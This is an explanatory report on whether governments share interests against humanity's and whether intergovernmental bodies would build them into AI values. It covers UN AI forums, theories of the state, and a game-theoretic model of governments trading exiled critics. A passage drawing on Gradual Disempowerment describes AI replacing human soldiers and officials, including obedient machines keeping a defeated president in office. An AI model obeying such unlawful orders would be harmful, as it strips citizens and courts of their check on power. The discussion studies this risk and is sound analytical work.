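# Do governments share interests that diverge from humanity's, and would their joint bodies write them into AI?

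## The argument and the terms it uses

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by governments, companies and others to agree across borders on how people build and use AI systems. Much of that effort now takes place in meetings of governments. According to one argument, governments all want to be able to govern, however much they quarrel, so a body in which only governments vote would give AI systems values that serve states at the expense of people.

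In an invented case, delegates from every government are drafting a common rule for AI systems and must decide how it should treat anonymous critics. A police officer has three years of posts by an unnamed writer who attacks the interior minister. He asks an AI system to identify her from her style, photographs and posting times. Some delegations want the system to help any police force that asks. Others want to require a judge's order first, and a few would allow help only if the writer has threatened somebody. After a week they all agree to this wording: "The system shall assist competent authorities acting under national law." Each government still decides what its own law permits, so none has given anything up. The writer has the same legal protection as before the meeting, but the police now have a much better tool for identifying her.

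The same agreed wording also helps a man who gets death threats from an anonymous account and wants the police to find the sender quickly.

### State, government and people

The argument works only if "state", "government" and "country" have distinct meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A state is the lasting organisation that rules a territory, with its police, courts, army and tax office. A government is the group of office-holders who direct the state at a given time and speak for it abroad. An election can remove a government overnight, but the police and their files remain. The people are those who live under a state's rule, and humanity is the people of all states together.

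In the invented case, the minister may want the critic found because the posts embarrass her. That interest is her own and probably ends when she leaves office. The police want to be able to trace anonymous accounts whoever the minister is. The leader of the opposition may defend the writer this year but want to use the tool after winning an election. The people have no single view, since they include the writer, her readers and the man with the death threats.

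At an international conference, only the government speaks for a country. When a newspaper reports that a country voted for a text, it means that a diplomat voted on instructions from the officials then in office. Citizens who disagreed with those instructions had no separate vote.

### Consensus and majority votes

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or conference in which only governments have a vote, though companies, charities and scientists may attend and speak. Governments are still founding such bodies for AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The new organisation is explicitly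 intergovernmental, and the agreement commits it to a "people-centered approach".

Under a consensus rule a decision passes only if no member objects, so each member has a veto. A government that mildly dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through, but the rule gives a great deal of power to whichever government is willing to agree to the least. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a consensus-based convention that 128 countries have ratified. Seven countries had proposed to start negotiating a set of rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explained that any single country could block a deal, which made a weak agreement likely.

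Under majority voting, a draft can pass despite objections, as one did in the same month. Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI governance to the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57. *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that Brazil, India and China voted for it and that 42 states abstained. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected, and puts abstentions at 47. Under consensus, any one of the 57 opponents could have blocked the draft. Because the committee decided by majority and abstentions do not count, the votes of 79 of the UN's 193 member governments were enough to pass it. The full Assembly was due to take up the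 text in December.

The General Assembly adopts texts both by consensus and by recorded vote, sometimes within an hour. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both at one meeting in August 2025. The Assembly set up a new forum on AI by consensus, then passed a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, by a recorded vote in which only the United States voted against.

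A text adopted by consensus contains only what every government can accept. A majority can adopt a text that a large minority strongly opposes, but that text isn't evidence of what governments as such have in common, and the outvoted governments have little reason to carry it out. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations in any case.

### What an AI system's values are

In this report, an AI system's values are the steady tendencies in what it does: which requests it helps with, which it refuses, and whose interest it puts first when two people want different things. Having values in this sense doesn't imply having feelings or beliefs. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an artificial agent, unlike a human one, has no inherent values, because its "values" are objectives that people have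 programmed. "Programmed" is slightly inaccurate for systems that learn much of their behaviour from examples, but people could still have made those systems' tendencies different through training, written instructions or law.

Somebody has to choose how the system responds, because it will do something in every case. When the officer uploads the posts, the system starts work on them, declines, or perhaps asks for a court order. A developer who never thought about anonymous critics has still released a system that will do one of these things, and has left the choice to chance during training.

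LaCroix borrows from economics the model of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. He defines the problem of aligning AI with human values as one that arises when the agent's objective differs from what the principal wants, or when one side knows things that the other does not. An AI system can also have several principals, or people with a claim to be treated as principals, who want different things. A system may perform almost perfectly, and openly, and still be misaligned because it serves one group to the detriment of another. In the police case, the system that names the writer would be perfectly aligned from the officer's point of view, so LaCroix would ask whom the system is aligned with and whom it harms.

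The same model applies to the people who would write the rule. LaCroix gives citizens and their elected representatives as an ordinary example of principal and agent. Extending that example slightly gives a chain of delegation from citizens to their government, from the government to its diplomats, and from the diplomats' agreed text to an AI system. Delegation can go wrong at each link, particularly where citizens cannot see what their diplomats traded away.

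A state-centric value is a rule for AI behaviour that favours a state's power or security over people's interests when they conflict. A human-centric value is a rule that gives weight to states only so far as they serve people. "Help any police force that asks" is state-centric. A rule that lets an AI help police, under a court's control, to find someone who has made death threats could well be human-centric, even though the police gain from it.

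### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The closest real counterpart to the invented committee is the forum that the General Assembly created in August 2025. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes it as the first universal forum under an Assembly mandate where governments and others can deliberate together on AI governance.

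The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the Dialogue's mandate. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its seven subjects include human rights, human oversight of AI systems (with transparency and accountability), safety, open-source models and help for countries with little AI capacity of their own. The mandate does not cover military AI. The same resolution set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Their yearly report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

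All 193 UN member states may attend, represented by diplomats from their UN missions. Companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics may also attend. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A government representative and a non-governmental one jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions.

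The Dialogue makes no decisions, and the UN describes it as "not a negotiating forum". Each session ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. The 2026 co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system. The UN presents these as the co-chairs' observations. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation, points out in *UN AI Governance* that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it.

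The Dialogue does not set any AI system's values. Developers don't have to change their models because of what anyone said in Geneva, and the resolution gives nobody the power to make them. The Dialogue is also not an intergovernmental body in the sense defined above, because nobody votes.

It may move closer to being one. The co-chairs of the second session (New York, 3–4 May 2027) must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance before the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. They are to take others' contributions into account, but the agreement will be among governments. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree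 on more than the minimum every member will accept. Meanwhile, on 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as reported in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, thinks that the UN put governments at the centre of AI governance and gave everyone else a consultative role. He also reports that mass surveillance and military uses got considerably less attention at the first session than safer topics, which he attributes to diplomats protecting the harmony of the meeting. This is ambiguous evidence for the argument. Governments might avoid surveillance because they disagree about it, which would count against the idea that they share an interest in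 it, or because none of them wants outsiders discussing its own practice, which would count in favour.

Whether a government mentions human rights in its statements and drafts is a poor guide to how it treats its critics. EJIL:Talk! contributors found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights explicitly in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not. The draft that Russia later took to the Second Committee, with North Korea and Belarus among its co-sponsors, stresses the protection of human rights, according to 72news.ru.

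### The five premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Governments have interests of their own in governing. Whoever holds office gains from certain powers, such as the power to find out who is behind an anonymous account, and gains from them as an office-holder, whatever the country or the ideology.
2. Rival governments share these interests. Two governments that spy on each other may both want AI systems that answer to the police at home.
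3. Some of the shared interests conflict with humanity's interests.
4. Bodies of governments keep what governments share and lose what divides them. The invented committee lost the judge's order, on which delegations disagreed, and kept national law, on which they did not.
5. What such bodies agree on would reach AI systems. A sentence in a UN document changes nothing for the writer until a developer builds a system that follows it.

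These claims are supposed to imply that governments' joint bodies would give AI systems state-centric values. That inference is a little too quick, because governments also share interests that people welcome, such as protecting children, and a body that keeps whatever governments share would keep those too. The result would be a mixture, so the argument works only if the harmful part is large enough to matter. The argument also leaves open who should write the rules instead. A company that decides alone what to do about anonymous critics has interests too, and some of its customers may be police forces.

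All five premises have to hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about 33%. The premises are surely not independent, since evidence that governments share an interest in surveillance also makes it more likely that their joint texts protect surveillance. Each premise can also be true to a degree. The calculation is still a good reason not to accept the conclusion just because each step sounds plausible.

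Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are empirical. Evidence can bear on what governments want, whether rivals want the same things, what survives a negotiation and whether developers follow the result, though premise 5 is largely a forecast. Premise 3, the claim of conflict with humanity's interests, is partly empirical, because surveys can show what people want and history can show what surveillance has done to them. The rest is moral. Two people could agree on every fact about the officer and the writer and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, or about whether a state matters only for what it does for people. Someone who thinks a nation's survival is valuable in itself may accept the other four premises and see nothing wrong with the result.

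## What a government wants because it governs

Premise 1 is that people who govern gain from certain powers because of their position rather than their character. Showing that some rulers are greedy or cruel wouldn't establish this, since greedy and cruel people exist in every occupation. A new interior minister with a good record on civil liberties will still have a police force to run and rivals who want her job, and she may soon want to know who writes anonymous posts, as her predecessor did. Historians, sociologists and economists argued over versions of this claim long before anyone built an AI system, and they mostly began with taxes and war.

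### Taxes, war and records

A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argues that many governments fit this description, because they provoke or invent some of the threats from which they protect their citizens. He borrows a model from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince spends 50 million pounds on holding off foreign enemies and controlling his own subjects. The prince collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million, which Lane calls tribute. Lane expected the tribute to depend on who in effect owned the government. If citizens did, officials would keep both costs and tribute low. A monarch would push the tribute as high as he could, and officials who owned the government themselves would also raise their own pay.

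In Tilly's account, surveillance is a by-product of war. A lord who wants to beat his neighbours needs men, food and money. To get them, he has to find out what his people have, and disarm or buy off the local magnates who would otherwise take it first. Tax offices, courts and police forces develop from these efforts and remain after the war. Rulers watched and controlled their populations because it helped them win wars, and Tilly doesn't think they set out to build modern states.

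The rulers in this story need no particular ideology, as premise 1 requires. But Tilly says that his essay offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", and it covers only a few centuries of European history. Some of his figures do fit his account. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and he reports that taxes seldom fell back to their old level after a war. But a government with war debts has to keep taxing whether or not its ministers want more power.

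The political scientist Margaret Levi developed a general theory of rulers' interest in revenue in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, uses her definition of "predatory" rule, in which rulers tend to raise as much revenue as their bargaining power and transaction costs allow. These transaction costs are the costs of finding out what people own, agreeing terms with them and making them pay. A ruler is better off with a tax that brings in 30 and costs 5 to collect than with one that brings in 40 and costs 25.

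Taxes cost least to collect from people who pay more or less willingly. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay because they think they get something in return and that their neighbours are paying too, though they also know they would be penalised for refusing. A ruler who wants revenue therefore has a reason to be fairly trustworthy. Elections don't remove the interest in revenue. The essay on Athens suggests that predatory rule there arose from bargaining between politicians and the poor majority.

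Tilly's tax collectors and Levi's rulers both need to know who lives where and what they own. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how officials make a population "legible", or easy to read from an office in the capital. Villagers who have no surnames and measure land in their own units understand one another, but an outsider can hardly tax them. Officials responded with permanent surnames, land maps, standard measures and registers. In 1849, for example, the Spanish government of the Philippines ordered people to take surnames.

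Legibility serves both good and bad purposes. In 1941 the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam drew a map of where the city's Jews lived. Scott comments that the same records could in principle have helped officials feed these residents. An AI system that identifies a writer from her style extends legibility to a part of life that no register has covered.

### Officials and the owners of property

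Many Marxists would explain all this without premise 1. They think a state serves whichever class owns the land and factories, so a police chief who breaks a strike is acting for the factory owners, and governing creates no separate interest.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol disagreed in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Miliband, in *State Power and Class Interests*, quotes her view that a state has "a logic and interests of its own", which need not match those of the dominant class. Officials and landowners draw their income from the same economy, and when a foreign war threatens, officials need money that the landowners have. On her account, the French crown ran short of funds in the 1780s and tried to tax the landed elite, who blocked the reform, and the deadlock helped bring down the monarchy. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Autonomous Power of the State*, draws from this work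 a rudimentary theory of how officials gain independence, in which they face pressure from classes at home and rival states abroad and can play one off against the other.

*Revising State Theory* (Block, 1987) assumes, more bluntly, that the people who manage a state pursue power, prestige and wealth for themselves. Block argues that they so often do what business wants because they depend on investment. When investors dislike a government's plans they invest less, without anyone organising it. Jobs and tax receipts fall, the government becomes unpopular, and its leaders are likely to lose office. Officials who foresee this will look after investors from the start.

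If Block is right, officials should grow bolder whenever that threat loses its force. He thinks this happened in the twentieth century's depressions, wars and postwar reconstructions. In a depression investment has already collapsed, and in a war government orders keep the factories busy, while currency controls stop money from leaving the country. Block reports that state activity grew most dramatically in these periods. In Germany after 1936, the Nazi government used contracts, raw materials and import permits to make firms so dependent on it that they could no longer refuse. The owners kept their property and often did very well, but they had no say in the regime's direction.

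People whose country is under attack also want their government to do more, so we can't tell how much of a government's wartime growth comes from officials' ambition and how much from public demand. The German case is better evidence against the Marxist view, because the Nazi regime followed policies that owners no longer wanted. But it's poor evidence about office-holders in general, because the Nazis had a programme of their own.

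### The stationary bandit

Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. The economist Mancur Olson explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Roving bandits take everything and leave, so people have little reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share. He can collect more in later years if his victims have more to tax, so he pays for order and other public goods.

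Suppose that output is 20√G, where G is spending on public goods. More spending brings more output, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The ruler takes half of output in tax. (Olson's ruler chooses the rate at which any increase would discourage so much work that revenue fell. The example just assumes a half.)

If the ruler spends 25, output is 20 × 5 = 100. He collects 50, pays for the public goods and keeps 25, while his subjects keep 50. He has no reason to spend more, because one more unit would raise output by about 2, and his half of that, about 1, would only give him his money back. Olson's general rule is that a ruler stops spending when the last unit raises output by the reciprocal of his share, which is 2 for a ruler who takes half and 3 for one who takes a third.

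Society as a whole gains from more spending until one more unit adds only one unit of output. That happens when G is 100 and output is 200.

| Who decides | Public spending | Output | Left after public spending | Ruler keeps | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler who takes half | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Ruler who takes 80% | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
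| Best choice for society as a whole | 100 | 200 | 100 | depends on the tax | depends on the tax |

The ruler's interest overlaps a good deal with his subjects'. They have nothing under the roving bandit but 50 under the ruler, even if he doesn't care about them. But he wants less public spending than would benefit them. Raising it from 25 to 100 would add 100 to output. He would collect 50 of that and pay the whole extra 75, so he would lose 25 while his subjects gained 50.

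His subjects could offer him 30 to do it anyway, and everyone would be better off. But Olson points out that no judge can overrule an autocrat, so he could take the 30 and go on spending 25. The economist Roger Myerson finds the same weakness in a ruler's promises to his supporters, who help him win power in the hope of a reward but may not be needed afterwards. Someone who wants to govern therefore sometimes has reason to accept constitutional limits on his power, because they make his promises more believable and may help him beat a rival who accepts none.

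Other economists think Olson's ruler is too benign. Polak and Moselle (2005) argue in *A Model of a Predatory State* that such rulers supply the public goods that raise revenue, not necessarily those that make people better off, and that people can end up worse off once taxes change. In the example, a ruler who can take 80 per cent of output spends more on public goods than one who takes half, and output is higher, but his subjects keep 32 instead of 50. Citizens also value being able to criticise the government anonymously, which adds very little to tax receipts.

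Olson also thought that rulers who expect a long reign treat people better. If a mill is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to govern for twenty years gains more by taxing it than by seizing it, while one who expects to fall within two years gains more by seizing it. Robinson (1999), in *When is a State Predatory?*, disputes the general point. Public investment also strengthens people outside the ruling group, who may then push the ruler out, and a ruler who values the future has more to lose if that happens.

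In the example, suppose the ruler has a 60 per cent chance of keeping his office and its income if he spends 25 on roads and schools, but a 90 per cent chance if he spends 9. When he spends 9, output is 60 and he keeps 21 if he stays in office. His expected income is therefore 18.9, compared with 15 if he spends 25. So he spends 9, and his subjects keep 30 instead of 50. The interest in staying in office is probably more important for premise 1 than the interest in revenue, because surveillance and control of information directly help a government stay in office.

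Skaperdas (2011) adds that where several such rulers compete, they use up the gains from order in fighting one another for power.

According to Olson, elected governments have less interest than autocrats in taxing the economy heavily, even if their leaders are just as selfish. The majority that elects them earns its living in the economy it taxes, so it loses more than an autocrat does when high taxes shrink that economy, and it stops raising them sooner. He is less hopeful about lobbies, because a group with 1 per cent of national income has reason to stop taking more for itself only when society's loss reaches a hundred times the group's gain.

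### Taxpayers, soldiers and staff

Even an absolute ruler has nothing to tax unless people work, and rulers have needed people to fight and run offices. Tilly argues that this dependence gave ordinary people some leverage, and that where they vigorously resisted taxes and war-making, rulers conceded guaranteed rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, which builds on Levi, predicts that rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers will provide more public goods and be more accountable, and that people with little bargaining power will face more coercion.

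*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this leverage away. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and a government would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens' education. Automated police and armies would make a government less dependent on human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, or stage a coup if the government antagonises them too much. AI could also draft and interpret laws, a task in which officials now use their own judgement. Better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. All this could happen without anyone seizing power, because governments would adopt AI when it was cheaper and their rivals were adopting it.

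The paper's nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Its government can keep the army and the elite loyal with money that ordinary people didn't earn, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Tilly noticed something similar among clients of the United States and the Soviet Union, which got weapons from their patrons and so could put unusual effort into controlling their own populations and still survive.

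Kulveit and colleagues may overstate how well dependence has protected people. Slave owners depended heavily on slaves. Prussia's rulers needed a large army from a small population, and according to Tilly the effort militarised much of German social life. A government that doesn't need soldiers has no reason to conscript anyone. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states committed atrocities while they depended on people, but claim that dependence limited how badly people could be treated, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

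Elections are a harder problem for the argument. Retired people pay little tax on wages and don't serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, in large part because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. As long as elections decide who governs, politicians will need voters, whatever machines can do. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections decide who governs only because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result. If a defeated president could use obedient machines to stay in office, a pensioner's vote would protect him much less. That's a fair answer, but it applies only to a state far more automated than any today, and it depends on whether the machines' values would let them obey an unlawful order.

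Olson's history suggests another objection. He thought that the masses rarely overthrow a ruler, because each rebel bears all the risk of her own actions and gets a tiny part of the benefit. In his account, democracy began in England in 1689 because no leader was strong enough to defeat all the others. The leaders agreed to share power through Parliament and protected themselves from one another with independent courts and a Bill of Rights. If democracy came from a balance among powerful groups, AI might not upset that balance, provided that several groups controlled AI systems of their own.

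That objection is weaker than it looks, because the men who shared power in 1689 were a small part of the population. Olson argues that others later got the vote because they were profitable to deal with and hard to suppress. AI could make people less profitable to deal with and easier to suppress.

A government could also come to depend on a few AI companies for most of its tax revenue, much as officials in Block's account depend on investors. Most citizens would then have lost their leverage, but the companies could still limit what the government did.

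So the argument gives good reason to expect that governments would have weaker incentives to look after people if AI replaced most of their work. It doesn't show that governments would stop looking after them, and the outcome probably depends a lot on whether elections and courts still work when that happens.

### Whether a state can want anything

A sceptic could say that these theories treat a state as a single person with its own money and plans. In the invented case, the police want the tool that identifies the writer, the data protection office wants to restrict it, the finance ministry doesn't want to pay for it, and a judge may throw out the evidence. Econlib's *The State as Class* mocks theories in which a bureaucracy "has a class interest without being a class". It is aimed at Marxist accounts of countries where the state owns everything, but anyone who says governments have a class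 interest, meaning an interest that people have because they govern, could be mocked in the same way.

Premise 1 doesn't require a state to be a single agent. The sceptic is right that a state has no wishes beyond those of the people who work in it or direct it, so "the state wants to watch us" is shorthand at best. But landlords have no common mind and compete for tenants, and nearly all of them gain when rents rise. The historical research doesn't rely on a single agent either. A summary from the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) describes studies in which "states, or parts of states" took initiatives beyond what any social group had demanded, and it names administrative and coercive organisations as the likely source.

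If only office-holders have interests, then a government's interests are the ones that come with particular jobs. A head of government usually wants to stay in office, so she needs revenue, officials who do as she asks and early news of her opponents' plans. The police gain from easier access to data, whoever the minister is. But the head of the data protection office gains from stronger privacy rules, so some government jobs come with an interest in limiting the rest of the government.

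How long rulers expect to stay in power also affects what they want. Block points out that where two parties alternate in power, it's generally foolish for either to take excessive steps to keep it. The tool that finds the minister's critics today will belong to her rival after she loses an election, so if she expects to lose, she may come to favor requiring a judge's order to use it. A president for life doesn't have that worry. Beliefs matter too. Many ministers sincerely see themselves as trustees for the public, but one who thinks the opposition would ruin the country has even more reason to want to know what it's planning.

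Premise 1 is therefore true in a weaker form. Nearly everyone who heads a government has some reason to want revenue, information about the population and security in office. How far they will go to get these depends on how long they expect to stay in power and who can stop them.

Officials whose jobs give them an interest in limiting government power also have less say in international negotiations. Diplomats take instructions from the head of government and the foreign ministry, who may consult the interior ministry first. Judges don't send delegations, and data protection offices are seldom asked to comment on the draft.

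## How rival governments can share an interest

Two governments can arm against each other while both wanting their police to be able to trace anonymous critics. Premise 2 is that rival governments share class interests like this one, which they have because they govern.

The idea of a class interest comes from Karl Marx, who knew that people in the same position often don't act together. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), he described millions of French peasants who lived in much the same way on small plots but had little to do with one another, and compared them to potatoes in a sack. They were a class in one sense, but they had no organisation and couldn't defend their interests in their own name. A few years earlier, he had written that workers were already a class in relation to their employers before they organised and became a class "for itself". He and Friedrich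 Engels also wrote that members of a class come together only when they have to fight another class, and are otherwise hostile competitors.

So quarrels between governments don't refute premise 2. Factory owners compete with one another too, but they can still share an interest in low wages. There are fewer than 200 governments, and they keep embassies in one another's capitals, so they can also organise much more easily than peasants could. Whether they have any reason to act together depends on what kind of interest they share.

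### Parallel, joint and positional interests

Two governments have a parallel interest when each wants the same kind of thing for itself, whether or not the other gets it. They have a joint interest when they gain by securing something together. A positional interest is an interest in having more than others, so not everyone can satisfy it. For example, only one general can have the strongest army in a region, even if all of them want it.

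A parallel interest gives governments no reason to help one another, though it may lead them to leave one another alone. The interest can become joint when a single decision settles the matter for all of them. Landlords who each want to charge more rent, for example, have no need to meet until parliament debates rent control. In the invented case, each interior minister could once have bought tools for identifying writers without caring what other ministers bought. If police in many countries use the same AI system, one rule about anonymous critics applies to all of them, so the ministers have a reason to negotiate it together.

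Supporters of the argument usually name four things that governments want.

| What governments want | Main kind of interest | What rivals can share | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance capacity | Parallel | Rules that let each watch its own population | They spy on one another |
| Control of information | Parallel | A rule that each decides what people may read at home | Each wants to reach the other's public |
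| Sovereignty | Joint | Recognition and non-interference | Each wants exceptions for itself |
| Military advantage | Positional | Freedom from outside limits, and keeping weapons from non-state groups | Only one can be the strongest |

Surveillance is mainly a parallel interest, because a government can watch its own population whether or not its neighbours watch theirs. But part of it is joint, since police want evidence stored on servers abroad, and one purpose of the UN cybercrime treaty is to help them get it.

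Governments' interest in controlling information is also mainly parallel, but they can obstruct one another, since a government that censors foreign news at home may pay for broadcasts abroad. Cooley (2015), in *Countering Democratic Norms*, reports that Russia launched Sputnik, a state-run news outlet, in 34 countries in 2014. Governments could make the interest joint by agreeing on "internet sovereignty", the idea that each state controls the internet on its own territory. Harnisch (2020), in *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy?*, studies how this idea spreads through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional group that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001.

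Sovereignty is different because no government can supply it for itself. It consists largely of other governments' acceptance that a government may rule its territory and speak for it. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they controlled the ministries and the border posts. But the United States froze about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves that were held there, and a diplomat from the fallen government kept Afghanistan's seat at the UN. Governments recognize one another, and each can rely more on that recognition when the others respect it too.

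Governments that share an interest in a rule would each also like to be exempt from it. Russia and China defend non-interference as a principle, but according to Ginsburg (2020), in *Authoritarian International Law?*, both increasingly stir up trouble inside other countries, with methods that include election manipulation and fake news. A government can break the rule and still want others to follow it.

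Military advantage is relative, so if two rivals each double their missiles, both have spent money and neither has gained on the other. Rivals can still share an interest in freedom from outside limits, though this is usually a second choice. Each would most like to limit the other and stay free itself, but since the other won't agree to that, both may settle for no limits at all. A government that is falling behind may prefer limits on everyone, which is one reason governments disagree in the talks on autonomous weapons.

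Rivals can also agree to keep weapons away from anyone who isn't a state. In 2004 the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Most people would welcome that, even though the resolution doesn't require the five to give up any of their own weapons.

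### Hosting each other's critics

Critics who flee abroad are a good test of premise 2, because governments can use them against one another. Suppose two neighbouring governments, North and South, each have critics who have fled to the other. Each government must decide whether to host the other's critics or return them. A host gets information about its neighbour and some leverage over it, worth 2. The neighbour loses 3, because its critics can now broadcast and raise money where its police can't reach them. Returning the critics brings no gain or loss.

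The table gives North's result first and South's second.

| | South returns exiles | South hosts exiles |
|---|---|---|
| **North returns exiles** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **North hosts exiles** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

North does better by hosting South's critics, whatever South does. If South returns North's critics, North gets 2 by hosting and 0 by returning. If South hosts them, North gets −1 by hosting and −3 by returning. South is in the same position, so both host and each gets −1, though each would have got 0 if neither had hosted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty to return exiles is therefore worth 1 to each government, even if the two detest each other.

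Under the treaty, the exiles go to prison, and the table does not include their loss. They had been safe because each government wanted leverage over the other, whether or not either cared about them.

Even after signing the treaty, North would be tempted to cheat, because it would gain 2 by quietly letting South's critics stay. But if South found out and stopped returning exiles too, North would lose 1 in every later year, so cheating benefits only a government that expects to lose power within about two years. Secure governments are therefore best able to keep a bargain like this.

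A ruler who might fall from power has another reason to hesitate, because his successor could use the treaty to have him returned. If he would lose 20 by being returned, a yearly chance of more than 5 per cent that he will need refuge outweighs the 1 he gains from the treaty. So only rulers who expect to stay in power share the interest in returning exiles.

The SCO's members have signed treaties much like the one between North and South. Ginsburg explains that many extradition treaties between two countries contain an exception for political offences, which liberal states promoted in the nineteenth century because they didn't want to help illiberal ones catch dissidents. In the late twentieth century, some governments narrowed the exception so that it no longer protected anyone whom a multilateral treaty, such as one on terrorism, obliged both countries to prosecute or extradite. In 2001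 the SCO's members signed a treaty of that kind against the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. If one member accuses a critic of separatism, the exception may therefore no longer protect that critic from being extradited by another member.

Later agreements went further. According to Cooley, the SCO's 2009 treaty on terrorism and a 2012 security agreement among the Gulf monarchies both provide for a shared blacklist, let members extradite suspects on a mere accusation, and allow one member's security services to investigate on another's territory. Linzer and Schenkkan, quoted in Cotierro and Haggard (2022), found that this kind of regional cooperation forces exiles to flee further away or keep quiet.

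Governments have used these arrangements against each other's dissidents. After the July 2009 riot in Urumqi, in western China, Kyrgyzstan detained the organisers of an anti-China protest, while Kazakhstan and Russia extradited suspects and dissidents at China's request. Chaudhry (2026) reports in *Silencing Civil Society* that in 2023 Russian authorities sent back a Tajik activist who had protested outside his country's embassy in Moscow, and that a court in Tajikistan sentenced him to 18 years. She also cites a database that records 390 cases between 1991 and 2019 in which governments acted against exiled activists, with Uzbekistan, China, North Korea, Türkiye and Russia as the leading sources.

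These cases fit the game only roughly. Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan are much weaker than China and trade heavily with it, so they may have been doing a powerful neighbour a favour without expecting exiles in return. Chaudhry reports research in which autocracies reached exiles more easily in countries that were allies, shared economic interests with them or protected human rights weakly. Alliance and trade explain those results at least as well as a common interest in governing does.

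India and Pakistan are a better test because they have fought several wars. In 2017 both joined the SCO, which treats separatism as an evil. Their membership suggests that both like the principle, but each still accuses the other of following the hosting strategy by sheltering armed separatists.

The Gulf monarchies, which resemble one another far more, couldn't keep their bargain either. Qatar went on hosting its neighbours' critics and the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which embarrassed them. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and three allies cut Qatar off and demanded that it close the channel and hand over people they wanted. Qatar refused, and the blockade ended in 2021 with Al Jazeera still on air. Qatar's rulers presumably valued hosting the critics and the channel more than their neighbours' goodwill.

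### Leagues of rulers

In 1713 a French clergyman, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, proposed a league of Europe's rulers, with a permanent congress to settle their disputes and a common army to enforce its decisions. Each ruler would have had the others' help against rebellious subjects as well as against invaders.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote a summary of the plan and then a criticism, which appeared after his death. C. E. Vaughan translated both in *Rousseau on War* (Rousseau, 1917). Vaughan's introduction says that the criticism concerns only whether rulers would ever adopt the plan, though readers sometimes remember it as an attack on the plan's insurance of princes against revolt. Rousseau did discuss that insurance, arguing that nobody could protect princes from revolt without also protecting subjects from tyranny, and that no prince would accept being forced to treat his own subjects justly.

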